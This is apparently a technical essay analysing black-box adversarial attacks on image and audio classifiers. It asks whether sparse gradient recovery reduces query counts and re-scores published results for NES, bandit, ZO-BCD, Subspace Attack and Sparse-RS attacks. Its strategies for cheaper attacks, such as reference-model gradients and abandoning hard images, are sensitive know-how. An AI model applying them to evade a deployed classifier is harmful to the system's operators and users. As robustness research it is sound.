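Real loss functions are curved, which affects the two approaches differently. At r = 0.08, a step along the rough estimate has to be 12.5 times as long as a step along g, and almost all of that movement is in directions unrelated to g. In a nearly linear classifier, such movement has little effect by itself. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, pure random noise would have to be about 41 times the permitted length to change the label.

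*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves a guarantee that allows for curvature. In the guarantee's worst case, curvature cancels half of the linear gain, so the subspace has to capture twice as large a fraction of the gradient's length. This quadruples the number of directions needed, to about 6,900. A step along the exact gradient can be much shorter than the limit, so it hardly needs this allowance. The break-even point therefore rises to about 1,300 nonzero derivatives.

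The guarantee also requires the gradient to change slowly, in this example by no more than about 1.3 per cent of its length over the estimated distance to the decision boundary. Few trained networks are likely to meet this condition everywhere, so 6,900 is not a reliable upper limit. Curvature can also help the attacker if the loss bends upwards along the path.

### Repeated steps

Splitting the queries among several steps doesn't change the rule for a linear loss, because small steps along fresh directions add up to a single average. The rule also holds approximately if the gradient turns along the way. If each of T steps uses q/T fresh directions, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so each can have length ε/√T and gains about ε√(q/d)‖g‖/T, where g is the gradient at that point. Sparse recovery, by contrast, may have to start again at each step. Ten recoveries within a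 total of 1,700 queries have about 170 each, enough for only about 18 nonzero derivatives. If the support stays the same, later rounds need only about s queries each to update the values, and the break-even point for ten rounds is about 100 nonzero derivatives.

Successive gradients tend to be similar. Ilyas and colleagues measured a typical cosine similarity of 0.9 between them along the path of an NES attack, so a sparse gradient might well keep many of the same nonzero coordinates from one step to the next.

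On real classifiers, a more accurate gradient estimate before each step may still be worth the queries it takes. *GRAPE* (2026) uses a statistical model of the loss to refine its estimate. On images with 784 and 1,024 coordinates, it needed about a fifth to a quarter of the queries that three related methods used. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the refinement contributed.

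### l∞ and l1 limits

Sparse recovery barely improves an attack under an l∞ limit, even if the gradient is very sparse. Suppose g has s nonzero derivatives of equal size. Each has magnitude ‖g‖/√s, while the crosstalk in an average over q random directions is about ‖g‖/√q. The ratio of signal to crosstalk is therefore √(q/s), which does not depend on d. With q = s, about 84 per cent of the signs of the nonzero derivatives are right, and the step gets 68 per cent of the full gain. For s = 100, sparse recovery would need 790 queries, and averaging with the same number gets 99.5 per cent of the gain. Errors in the averaged estimate on irrelevant pixels do not reduce the gain under this limit.

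For a dense gradient with normally distributed entries, the averaged estimate gives √(q/d) of the full l∞ gain. The r²d rule then applies again, with r now measured in l∞ changes.

But at the l∞ limits common in experiments, the rule greatly underestimates how accurate a gradient the attack needs. If the derivatives are normally distributed, a perfect sign step of 0.05 on Inception v3 would gain about 20.7‖g‖. The median image needs only 1.9 per cent of that, 0.398‖g‖, so about 100 random directions should be enough. Yet NES averaged 1,735 queries on its successful l∞ attacks, and keeping 20 per cent of the signs still left many images correctly classified. A step of 0.05 on every coordinate has a Euclidean length of nearly 26, which is probably too far for the linear approximation to hold.

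Sparsity matters more under an l1 limit, which bounds the sum of all the absolute changes. For a linear loss, the best step under this limit puts the entire change on the coordinate with the largest derivative (*Multiple Perturbation Attack*, 2022), so the attacker has to find a large derivative. If all the derivatives are normally distributed, the largest is about five times the typical size, and it reliably stands out from the largest crosstalk values only after about d random directions. If a few derivatives are much larger than the rest, the attacker can find one of them with far fewer queries.

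### Recovering only part of the gradient

A cosine of 0.08 requires only 0.64 per cent of the gradient's squared length, so an attacker might try to find just the largest derivatives. But the estimate of each derivative includes crosstalk from the whole gradient. After q random directions, the typical size of this crosstalk is ‖g‖/√q, and the largest of 268,203 such values is about five times that. A derivative therefore stands out only if its square is at least about 25‖g‖²/q.

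If s derivatives of equal size account for a share φ of the gradient's squared length, finding them by size alone takes about 25s/φ directions. This is below 1,700 only if s/φ is below about 69, so ten derivatives would have to account for at least 15 per cent of the squared length, and 50 for at least 73 per cent. CoSaMP can find them with fewer directions when the rest of the gradient is small, because it removes the crosstalk from derivatives it has already found.

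CoSaMP and the averaged estimate use the same slopes, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between them in advance. After each batch, the attacker can compute both directions and test each one with a single query. Trying sparse recovery therefore adds very little to the query count, even if the gradient turns out to be dense.

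## Whether the gradients of image classifiers are sparse

For an ordinary Inception v3 attacked under an l2 limit of 5, sparse recovery beats random directions only if at most about 245 of the 268,203 derivatives matter. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in this network's gradients, but Cai and colleagues described them as highly compressible.

### Two measurements of one network

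Ilyas and colleagues computed the gradient for 5,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. They sorted each gradient's entries by size, measured how much of the gradient's length the k largest entries account for, and averaged the result over all the images. They did this for pixels, for a standard family of wavelets, and for a basis from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. No small set of entries dominated in any of the three. They concede that the gradients might be sparse in some other basis, but they see no sign that the gradients of convolutional networks are fundamentally sparse.

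Cai and colleagues plotted the sorted gradient entries at 100 random points, computing the gradient at each point only within a randomly chosen 1,000-dimensional subspace. They took the decay of the curves as a sign of compressibility.

Cai, Lou and colleagues later cited the plot as grounds for assuming that gradients are approximately sparse. They expected gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients to be even sparser, because wavelets extract the important features of the data. The wavelet measurement by Ilyas and colleagues gives little support to that expectation. The loss can be sensitive to nearly all of an image's wavelet coefficients even when only a few of them are large.

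### A dense gradient also gives a falling curve

The sorted magnitudes of a vector's entries can fall steeply even when the vector is dense. For example, if we sort the absolute values of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 from largest to smallest, the first is about 3.4, the 100th is 1.6, the 500th is 0.67 and the last is about 0.001. The largest is more than 2,000 times the smallest.

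What matters is how much of the squared length the largest entries hold. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, derive a formula for this share when the entries are independent draws from one distribution. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the largest fraction κ of the entries holds

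κ (1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ))

The largest 10 per cent of entries by absolute value hold about 60 per cent of the squared length of a Laplace vector, and about 44 per cent for a normal distribution. In an Inception-sized gradient, 10 per cent is 26,820 derivatives, so neither figure means that the squared length is concentrated in a few derivatives.

So the two plots are consistent. A dense gradient with Gaussian or Laplace entries would produce a falling curve like the one Cai and colleagues describe, and would also show no significant sparsity by the measure Ilyas and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues point to their plot as an example of completely dense gradients.

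Their formal definition of compressibility requires more than a falling curve. It limits the i-th largest entry to i^(−1/p) times the gradient's length, for some p below 1. A Gaussian vector with 1,000 entries exceeds this limit from about the 13th largest entry onwards, and its 100th is more than five times too large. Checking the plotted curves against the limit would have been a real test of compressibility.

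The random subspaces also limit what the plot can show. Cai and colleagues give the dimension of their attack as 65,536. If each subspace was a random set of 1,000 coordinates, it contained on average only 1.5 of the gradient's 100 largest entries, so the plot shows little about the few derivatives that sparse recovery would need to find. If the subspaces instead had random orientations, the sorted components would look Gaussian whether or not the gradient was sparse.

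### How large a derivative must be to stand out

In an average over m random sign vectors, a derivative stands out from the crosstalk only if its share of the gradient's squared length exceeds about

(2 ln d)/m

For d = 268,203, this is the earlier threshold of about 25/m. With the 1,700 random directions that the attack on Inception v3 needs, the threshold is 1.5 per cent, so at most 68 derivatives could pass it. The largest entry of a Gaussian gradient of this size holds about 0.009 per cent, which is roughly 160 times too small, and the largest entry of a Laplace gradient holds about 0.03 per cent, roughly 50 times too small.

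A cleverer algorithm can subtract the crosstalk from derivatives that it has already found, but it can't subtract the tail. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) gives a number of measurements below which every algorithm fails to identify the positions of the nonzero entries when the measurements are noisy. If the tail acts as the noise, the condition for finding the k largest derivatives becomes

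m ≥ 2(1 − φ) ln(d − k)/β + k − 1

where φ is the share of the squared length that the k derivatives hold together and β is the share of the smallest of them. When φ is small, this is nearly the same threshold as before. When the tail vanishes, the first term disappears and only the k measurements needed to fit the values remain.

We can also use the formula to judge the settings Cai and colleagues chose for their attack. In each round, the attack picks 2,000 random pixels, assumes that ten of them matter and takes 50 measurements. If the ten have equal derivatives, they must account for at least 79 per cent of the gradient's squared length within those 2,000 pixels for any algorithm to locate them all. The ten largest of 2,000 Gaussian entries account for 5 per cent, and the ten largest of 2,000 Laplace entries for 10 per cent. If the gradients resemble either, the algorithm mostly picks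 the wrong pixels. The attack may still work, because changing the wrong pixels can also raise the loss, so its success wouldn't show that the algorithm had found the right ones.

### The measurement that would decide

The useful measure of sparsity is the share of each image's squared gradient length that comes from the largest 10, 100 or 245 of its 268,203 derivatives. The table compares the shares expected from dense gradients with those an attacker would need when working from 1,700 random slopes.

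| Largest derivatives | Gaussian gradient | Laplace gradient | Needed if the positions are known | Needed to locate them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.24% | 1.0% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.54% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 61% |
| 245 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 81% |

The fourth column is for an imaginary attacker whom an oracle tells where the largest derivatives are. That attacker fits the 1,700 slopes by least squares on those positions alone. The figure is the share at which the result points as close to g as the ordinary estimate, which uses every coordinate. It follows from an error formula by Gribonval and colleagues, in which the oracle's average squared error, relative to ‖g‖², is

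(1 − φ) / (1 − k/(m − 1))

The numerator is the tail, and the denominator shrinks as k approaches m because fitting more unknowns to the same slopes amplifies the errors the tail causes. The last column is calculated without the oracle, using the condition for locating the positions and assuming derivatives of equal size.

Neither dense gradient reaches the fourth column, let alone the fifth. Gribonval and colleagues proved more generally that if the entries come from a distribution with a finite fourth moment, there is a sampling rate m/d below which ordinary least squares has a smaller error than even the oracle. That rate is about 15 per cent for Laplace entries and about 4 per cent for a heavier-tailed generalised Gaussian distribution, which they fitted to the wavelet coefficients of small image patches. An attack on Inception v3 that uses 1,700 measurements has a sampling rate of 0.63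 per cent, which is below both.

The Laplace result is surprising because textbooks often justify l1 minimisation as the natural method for Laplace-distributed data. Gribonval and colleagues show that for such data the standard guarantee for l1 minimisation, which bounds the l1 error by the size of the tail, is no better than the error from estimating zero. As the dimension grows, l1 minimisation succeeds at every fixed sampling rate, however low, only when the distribution has infinite variance.

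The ratio (Σgᵢ²)² / Σgᵢ⁴ can summarize the whole curve in a single number. It is 100 for a gradient with 100 equal nonzero entries, about 89,000 for a Gaussian gradient of Inception's size, and about 45,000 for a Laplace gradient of the same size. Anyone who has the weights can compute it with only one backward pass per image, so a developer can easily check whether sparse recovery threatens a particular model.

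Ilyas and colleagues came closest to the decisive measurement, since they used every coordinate and many images. However, they averaged over the images, which can hide a minority of vulnerable images. If the 100 largest derivatives held 80 per cent of the gradient's squared length in one image out of twenty and 0.5 per cent in the rest, the average would be only 4.5 per cent.

The success of another attack, SimBA, also counts against extreme sparsity. According to Dohmatob and colleagues, SimBA fools a classifier on more than 98.6 per cent of ImageNet images after perturbing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. If only 100 derivatives were nonzero, a random set of that size would miss all of them about a third of the time. The argument isn't conclusive, since SimBA takes finite steps and a coordinate that is irrelevant at first may matter later. But so high a success rate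 is hard to explain if the loss depends on only a hundred coordinates near each image.

Gradients may well be concentrated in a weaker sense, for example on the object that the network recognises, but that doesn't help much. Even if the whole gradient lay on 1 per cent of the coordinates, recovery would take about 12,000 measurements by the s log(d/s) rule, seven times as many as random directions need.

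These results come from one convolutional network with standard training. Vision transformers and adversarially trained networks need separate measurements, and the required sparsity is different for a more robust model. In the earlier example of a model five times as robust, random directions need about 42,900 measurements, or 16 per cent of d, which is just above the rate at which the oracle overtakes least squares on Laplace data. If that model's gradients had Laplace entries, even an attacker who knew where the largest ones were would gain almost nothing.

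### Larger images and audio

A higher resolution doesn't by itself make a gradient sparser. If the derivatives keep the same distribution and its variance is finite, the formula of Gribonval and colleagues gives the largest 10 per cent of them the same share of the squared length at every size. For a Gaussian gradient that share is 44 per cent, whether the 10 per cent is 307 of 3,072 derivatives or 26,820 of 268,203. The number s of derivatives needed to capture a given share then grows in proportion to d, and so does the tail outside any fixed number of derivatives.

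When s/d is constant, s log(d/s) is proportional to d, so the number of queries sparse recovery needs grows linearly with d. Random directions need r²d queries, which also grows linearly with d if r stays the same. If r falls as 1/√d instead, random directions need a constant number of queries, while sparse recovery needs more as d grows.

Heavier tails would change this. Gribonval and colleagues found that distributions with infinite variance fit the wavelet coefficients of natural images well, for patches from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels. They conclude that images become arbitrarily compressible at very high resolution. They also found that the generalised Gaussian model that fits 8 × 8 patches fits larger ones badly, so judging compressibility from a small sample of coordinates can be misleading. These results do not imply a similar law for gradients, because gradients measure the sensitivity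 of a network rather than the content of an image.

A larger d often adds no unknowns. Suppose a service accepts images of 598 × 598 pixels and averages each 2 × 2 square before classifying. Each derivative with respect to the smaller image then appears four times in the full gradient, at a quarter of its size. Both d and the number of nonzero derivatives quadruple, so their ratio is unchanged. The same 268,203 numbers still determine the whole gradient.

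Cai, Lou and colleagues also use transforms that enlarge the problem. The network in their image experiments takes 268,203 pixel values as input, but their attack works on 676,353 wavelet coefficients, mainly because of how the transform treats the image's borders. They chose s rather than measuring it, setting it to between 1 and 10 per cent of d. Most runs used 5 per cent, or about 34,000 coefficients. As they raised s from 1 to 10 per cent, the average Euclidean length of the final perturbations fell from 22.6 to 13.1. This would make sense if the useful coefficients extended well beyond the top 1 per cent, although a larger s also meant more measurements per step.

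The audio attack represents a one-second clip of 16,000 samples by 111 frequencies at each sample, or 1,776,000 wavelet coefficients. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to these coefficients is a fixed linear function of the 16,000 derivatives with respect to the samples. One-sided differences on the samples would therefore determine the whole gradient with 16,001 queries.

The attack divides the coefficients into blocks of 295 and allows nine nonzero entries in each, or about 54,000 over the whole clip, which is more than three times the number of samples. Estimating every block once would take some 313,000 measurements, so there is no sparsity to exploit relative to the original signal. The attack takes fewer measurements because it stops long before it has covered all the blocks.

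Cai, Lou and colleagues also attacked clips sample by sample. The resulting perturbations were on average 1.6 decibels louder than the clip, whereas those from the wavelet attack with the smaller step size were 13.9 decibels quieter. They conclude that wavelets are far more effective for attacks, which may be true for their purpose, but the comparison doesn't show that the gradient is sparser in the wavelet basis. They measure loudness by the highest peak, and a change confined to a few samples needs tall peaks, while a change to a few wavelet coefficients spreads over many samples.

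### Neighbouring pixels and successive steps

Without assuming sparsity, an attacker can still use the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues tested this similarity by dividing each colour channel into square tiles and replacing each derivative with the average over its tile. Across 5,000 images, the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

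If the derivatives were independent, a gradient would have a cosine similarity of about 1/k with its version averaged over k × k tiles, because the averages keep one dimension in k². This is the right baseline for the comparison, and any similarity above it reflects real spatial structure. Ilyas and colleagues used six-pixel tiles in their attack, which gives a baseline of 0.17 and reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500.

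This can be consistent with the missing wavelet sparsity. Smooth signals have few large wavelet coefficients, but the smooth part may be only a fraction of the gradient. Suppose the similarity for six-pixel tiles were 0.5. The tile averages would then account for 25 per cent of the squared length, and the other 75 per cent could be spread over 260,000 fine details. That gradient is far from sparse in wavelets, yet the attacker can ignore the fine details and search only among the averages. The attacker knows the positions of the averages in advance, so there is no need to distinguish large derivatives from the crosstalk.

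Gradients also change slowly during an attack. The cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients is an average over 1,000 images, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the correlation remains significant even for steps with a Euclidean length of 4, about the total change they usually permit. An old estimate therefore remains partly useful. If each change in the gradient's direction were unrelated to the earlier changes, an estimate's similarity to the current gradient would fall by half after six or seven steps and by about two thirds after ten.

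### Subspaces that contain adversarial perturbations

Several results show that attacks succeed inside subspaces with far fewer dimensions than the input. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) confined an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier to random subspaces, using 1,000 images and at most 2,000 queries per image. Increasing the subspace dimension beyond about 500, compared with 3,072 for the full input, barely changed the failure rate or the number of queries. Yan et al. interpreted this as evidence that the problem has a lower intrinsic dimension than the input.

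Much of the result can be explained without assuming any special structure in the gradient. A random k-dimensional subspace captures about √(k/d) of the length of any d-dimensional gradient, which is 40 per cent when k is 500 and d is 3,072. The experiment therefore shows only that the attack can work without most of the gradient.

A subspace that captures more than √(k/d) is better evidence of structure. Dohmatob and colleagues collected gradient directions from 1,000 inputs and computed the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which show how closely the gradients of different inputs align. In each of their networks, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and a single perturbation along its eigenvector changed the network's decision on many inputs.

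They also prove that the subspace of the top k eigenvectors captures at least a fraction α of the gradient's length on a proportion of inputs of at least

1 − (1 − sₖ)/(1 − α²)

where sₖ is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, on a scale where all of them add up to at most 1. If ten eigenvectors gave sₖ = 0.5, an attacker could reach a cosine of 0.08, which is enough for the typical attack on Inception v3, on about half of all inputs by measuring ten slopes.

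Real ImageNet classifiers probably do not come close to this. The experiment used small networks that separated only two classes, either in simulated data or in images of handwritten zeros and eights, so their gradients would be expected to line up. A network with 1,000 classes has many different decision boundaries, and the PCA basis that Ilyas and colleagues tried on ImageNet did not concentrate the gradients.

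The gradients of other models are a more promising source of directions. Yan and colleagues computed the gradients of nine reference networks at the same image and measured how much of the target's gradient lay in the subspace they span. This subspace captured clearly more than nine random directions would, which is only 0.3 per cent of the squared length on CIFAR-10. The reference gradients are nearly orthogonal to one another, so each can capture a part of the target's gradient that the others miss. When few reference models are available, switching off random parts of one produces further useful directions, but adding random vectors to the set did not help.

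The image itself also hints at which coordinates matter. When Cai, Lou and colleagues restricted their attack to wavelet coefficients that are large in the original image, they discarded about two thirds of the coordinates on average, and the success rate rose from 92 to 96 per cent. The attacker can find these coefficients from the image without any queries.

Even when the gradient is dense, an attacker who knew the positions of its largest entries would need far fewer queries. The 121 largest entries of a Gaussian gradient, or the 35 largest of a Laplace one, are enough for a cosine of 0.08 on Inception v3, and the attacker could measure them one at a time with 122 or 36 queries. Random measurements can't identify those positions within 1,700 queries, but the attacker might find some of them using a similar model, without querying the target.

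## Query counts measured in attacks

Cai, Lou and colleagues made the closest comparison of sparse recovery with plain random directions, using untargeted attacks on Inception v3. ZO-SGD, a form of SPSA that averages ten random directions per step, changed the label of 78 per cent of the images and took a mean of 1,590 queries per successful attack. ZORO, which recovers a sparse gradient from 50 slopes per step, succeeded on 90 per cent but took 2,950 queries. ZO-BCD, which applies the same recovery to blocks of wavelet coefficients, succeeded on 92 per cent and took 2,131.

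ZORO averaged 59 steps to ZO-SGD's 159, but each of its steps uses five times as many queries, so it used 86 per cent more queries overall. Cai and colleagues, who introduced ZORO, describe its query count as "slightly worse".

### Counting the failures

All these means exclude failed attacks, which use the most queries because they run until the budget is exhausted. The means also make a method look worse when it succeeds on hard images. If one method fails on an image and another succeeds after 8,000 queries, only the second method's mean goes up.

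A fairer measure divides all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. With success rate p, this gives

queries per success = mean over successes + ((1 − p)/p) × budget

Cai, Lou and colleagues state in an appendix that this comparison allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. This matches the settings for ZO-SGD (up to 1,000 steps of ten queries each) and ZORO (200 steps of 50 queries each).

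| Method | Approach | Success rate | Mean queries to success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | Coordinate differences | 78% | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| ZO-SGD | Random directions | 78% | 1,590 | 4,400 |
| ZO-AdaMM | Random directions with momentum | 81% | 1,720 | 4,100 |
| ZORO | Sparse recovery on pixels | 90% | 2,950 | 4,100 |
| ZO-BCD | Sparse recovery on wavelet coefficients | 92% | 2,131 | 3,000 |
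| ZO-BCD, large coefficients only | The same, where the image's own coefficients are large | 96% | 1,662 | 2,100 |

ZORO now needs slightly fewer queries than ZO-SGD and about as many as ZO-AdaMM, which does not assume sparsity. The best ZO-BCD variant needs about half as many queries as any of the three.

The gap between ZORO and ZO-SGD is too small to mean much. Both success rates come from 100 images, and 78 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 69 to 85 per cent. Even if the mean query counts were exact, the uncertainty in the success rates would mean that ZO-SGD could need between 3,400 and 6,100 queries per success, and ZORO between 3,500 and 5,100.

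### Differences other than sparsity

Sparse recovery may not explain ZO-BCD's large lead, because it is only one of several differences between ZO-BCD and the other methods.

The methods probably didn't attack the same images. The figures for ZO-SCD, ZO-SGD and ZO-AdaMM match almost exactly those in *ZO-AdaMM* (2019), which tested 100 random images. Both later papers seem to have reused these results instead of rerunning the methods. But Cai, Lou and colleagues tested ZO-BCD on 1,000 images.

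The methods also had different objectives, and none had a fixed distance limit. The three older methods minimised the attack loss plus the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation, and *ZO-AdaMM* tuned their step sizes to make that sum small rather than to make the attacks succeed quickly. ZORO and ZO-BCD instead penalise the number of changed pixels or wavelet coefficients, so the penalty for changing a coordinate is the same however large the change.

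The size of the perturbations therefore matters, but the published figures are ambiguous. Cai, Lou and colleagues list an average "ℓ2 distortion" of 37.9 for ZO-SGD and 14.1 for ZO-BCD. The 37.9 agrees with a squared length in *ZO-AdaMM*, so the actual length is about 6.2. If the ZO-BCD figure is also squared, its perturbations have a length of about 3.8, much smaller than ZO-SGD's. If it is a plain length, they are more than twice as large as ZO-SGD's, and ZO-BCD may have saved queries by changing the images more.

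The comparison also depends on the choice of baselines. Neither of the sparse-recovery papers includes ZO-PSGD, a projected version of ZO-SGD, but *ZO-AdaMM* tested it. ZO-PSGD succeeded on 78 per cent of images after an average of 112 steps, or about 3,900 queries per success, which is slightly better than ZORO. Its perturbations were larger, with a length of about 7.8.

The published counts leave out the query for L(x) at each step. Including it favors ZORO, because it adds a tenth to ZO-SGD's count but only a fiftieth to ZORO's. The corrected counts are about 4,900 queries per success for ZO-SGD and 4,100 for ZORO.

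Details of ZO-BCD unrelated to sparse recovery had large effects on its query count. Changing how the wavelet transform treats the image's borders reduced the count from 3,000 to 2,200 queries per success, but raised distortion from 14.1 to 21.0. Restricting the attack to large coefficients reduced the count by about 900 queries.

The assumed sparsity level mattered less. Cai, Lou and colleagues varied it from 1 to 10 per cent of the coefficients:

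| Assumed share of nonzero coefficients | Success rate | Mean queries to success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 2,440 | 4,100 |
| 2.5% | 93% | 2,086 | 2,800 |
| 5% | 91% | 2,109 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 90% | 2,364 | 3,500 |

A tenfold change in s altered the number of queries by a factor of less than 1.5. This may be because the number of measurements rises in proportion to s, so in every setting the attack changes about one coefficient for every five queries. The first setting did worst, though one might expect it to do best if 1 per cent of the coefficients carried nearly all of the gradient. This is weak evidence against such sparsity, since the recovery may have failed with so few measurements per block.

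A cleaner test would run SPSA and ZO-BCD on the same images, with the same wavelets, blocks and objective, and compare their success rates at equal distortion. The published attack results don't include this comparison, so they show that ZO-BCD is a good attack but not that sparse recovery is the reason.

The audio attacks have the same limitation. ZO-BCD made a speech-command classifier label 97.9 per cent of clips as a chosen wrong word, with a mean of 7,073 queries, but Cai, Lou and colleagues compare it with other attacks only by success rate and attack type. Their untargeted runs show that distortion was lower in the settings that used more queries. Attacking the samples directly took only 894 queries on average but produced the loudest perturbations. In the wavelet domain, a large step size took 2,502 queries, while a smaller one took 3,452 and made the perturbation about 7 decibels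 quieter.

### The bandit attack

Attacks that use other kinds of prior knowledge provide a useful standard of comparison. Ilyas and colleagues built theirs on two regularities, the similarity of successive gradients and the similarity of neighbouring pixels' derivatives. They call it a bandit attack, after a class of problems in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only what that action cost. Here the action is a guess at the gradient's direction. The attack keeps this guess as a vector v and improves it as it goes:

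1. Draw a random vector u and form two candidates, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is small.
2. Move the input a short distance h along each candidate and query the model at both points.
3. Shift v along u towards the candidate that gave the higher loss, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image a small step along v, put it back inside the permitted ball if necessary, and return to step 1 with the same v.

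Each round takes two queries. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, moving along v changes both loss values equally, so their difference measures only the slope along u. The update to v is then an ordinary random-direction estimate of the gradient. Unlike NES, which discards its estimate after each step, the bandit attack keeps adding to the same one, which lets it use the similarity of successive gradients.

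The attack uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels by storing v on a coarse grid of 50 × 50 cells per colour channel and enlarging it to fit the image before each query.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images with the usual limit of 10,000 queries. The last column again includes the queries used in failed attacks.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Limit | Failure rate | Mean queries to success | Mean on images NES solved | Queries per success |
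|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | l∞ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 4,600 |
| Bandit, temporal prior only | l∞ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 3,100 |
| Bandit, both priors | l∞ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,600 |
| NES | l2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 | 8,200 |
| Bandit, temporal prior only | l2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 | 7,100 |
| Bandit, both priors | l2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 | 3,700 |

The first two rows show that a mean over successes can be badly misleading. The temporal prior raised the l∞ attack's mean from 1,735 to 1,781 queries, but only because the bandit attack also solved half of the images on which NES had failed. On the images that NES could solve, the bandit attack needed 30 per cent fewer queries.

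With both priors, the attack needs about a third as many queries per success as NES under the l∞ limit and a little under half as many under the l2 limit. On the images NES solved, the savings are factors of 2.5 and 2.9. (The paper's text claims a factor of 5 for l2, which doesn't match its own table.)

Most of the gain under the l2 limit comes from the spatial prior. Adding the temporal prior alone saves only 14 per cent of queries there, compared with 33 per cent under the l∞ limit. A nearly linear loss would produce roughly this difference. Under an l2 limit, NES's small steps already add up to an average over all the directions tried, so reusing old estimates helps little. Under an l∞ limit, each step uses only the signs of the estimate, so it helps to have a good estimate before taking the signs.

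ZO-BCD's best variant needed 2,100 queries per success, while the bandit attack needed 3,700 under an l2 limit of 5. If ZO-BCD's distortion figures are squared l2 norms, it used fewer queries and, on average, smaller perturbations, which would be a strong result for a method based on wavelets and sparse recovery. If the figures are not squared, the two attacks were allowed such different perturbation sizes that their query counts can't be meaningfully compared.

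### Directions from other models

Yan and colleagues replace the random vector u in the bandit attack with gradients of reference models, which can be computed without querying the target. In each round, their Subspace Attack picks one of several reference models at random, switches off random parts of it, and computes its gradient at the current image. Two queries to the target then show whether to move the guess forwards or backwards along that gradient. A useless reference gradient wastes only two queries, so the attacker doesn't have to trust the reference models.

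For the ImageNet tests, Yan and colleagues trained three reference networks on 75,000 images outside the target model's training set. They ran all three attacks on the same 1,000 images under an l∞ limit of 0.05, again with a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Failure rate | Mean queries to success | Median queries to success | Queries per success | Queries per success if the attacker gives up at the median |
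|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 19.3% | 1,427 | 800 | 3,800 | at most 2,000 |
| Bandit, both priors | 4.2% | 887 | 222 | 1,300 | at most 460 |
| Subspace Attack | 1.1% | 462 | 96 | 570 | at most 190 |

The Subspace Attack needed less than half as many queries per success as the bandit attack and about a seventh as many as NES. The study also tested two other ImageNet networks. The Subspace Attack needed about 1,100 queries per success on PNAS-Net, compared with 2,800 for the bandit attack, and about 650 on SENet, compared with 1,700.

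The last column matters when judging a robustness claim. The medians are far below the means because a few hard images use up most of the queries. An attacker who can choose among many images, rather than having to fool the model on a particular one, can abandon the hard ones. At least half of the successes need no more than the median number of queries, so NES stopped at 800 queries per image succeeds on at least 40 per cent of images. Each success then takes at most 800/0.40, or about 2,000 queries. With the same strategy, the Subspace Attack can use under 200 queries per success.

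NES and the bandit attack also each needed about 17 per cent fewer queries per success here than in the tests by Ilyas and colleagues. The network, distance limit and budget were the same, so this difference roughly shows how much two laboratories' results for the same attack can differ. The gap between ZORO and ZO-SGD is smaller than this difference.

Better reference models reduce the number of queries more, but even poor ones help. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the bandit attack needed about 830 queries per success. Reference models trained on only 2,000 images reduced this to 420, and those trained on 10,000 reduced it to 240. When Yan and colleagues trained the reference models on the target's own training data, the mean fell to 59 queries with the models intact and 77 with up to a fifth of their units switched off. However, attacks using the intact models failed on 1.4 per cent of images,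 compared with 0.2 per cent for the others. After correcting for these failures, the attack needed about 200 queries per success with the intact models, twice as many as with the others.

Reference models help targeted attacks less than untargeted ones. With a limit of 50,000 queries on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, NES needed about 11,300 queries per targeted success and the Subspace Attack 6,700, or 41 per cent fewer. For untargeted attacks the reduction was 81 per cent. The bandit attack fell between NES and the Subspace Attack, but only after Yan and colleagues cut one of its learning rates to a hundredth of the published value. With the original setting it did worse than NES on all three networks they tried, so part of any published difference between attacks may be due to tuning.

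Query counts for attacks that use reference models don't include the work of collecting data and training those models. Croce and colleagues consider access to a similar model a more permissive setting and exclude such attacks from their comparisons. But many image classifiers are freely available, so a defender can't safely assume that an attacker doesn't have one.

### Random search

Some of the most efficient attacks never estimate a gradient. Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) repeatedly changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. Every candidate lies on the surface of the permitted ball, so even the first query uses the full distance allowed. In 2022, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described it as the state of the art for score-based attacks under l∞ and l2 limits, ahead of more sophisticated methods in success rate and query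 efficiency.

Square Attack probably has two advantages over finite differences. Its squares exploit the similarity between neighbouring pixels, as the bandit attack's coarse grid does. It also tests changes as large as those it will finally make, whereas a finite difference measures the slope for a tiny change.

Croce and colleagues' own method, Sparse-RS, applies random search to attacks that may change only k pixels. It starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step, it swaps some of them for other pixels with new random colours, queries the model once, and keeps the swap if the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class shrinks. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. On a VGG classifier for ImageNet, with k set to 150, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image it attacked, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

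This doesn't show that the classifier's gradient is sparse. Croce and colleagues also tested JSMA-CE, a white-box attack that computes the exact gradient and changes the pixels with the largest derivatives. If Sparse-RS succeeded by finding a few large derivatives, JSMA-CE should be hard to beat. With 50 pixels, the VGG network's error rate was 42.6 per cent under JSMA-CE and 98.2 per cent under Sparse-RS, including images the network misclassified before the attack. JSMA-CE did slightly better, at 49.6 per cent, when it used an estimated gradient.

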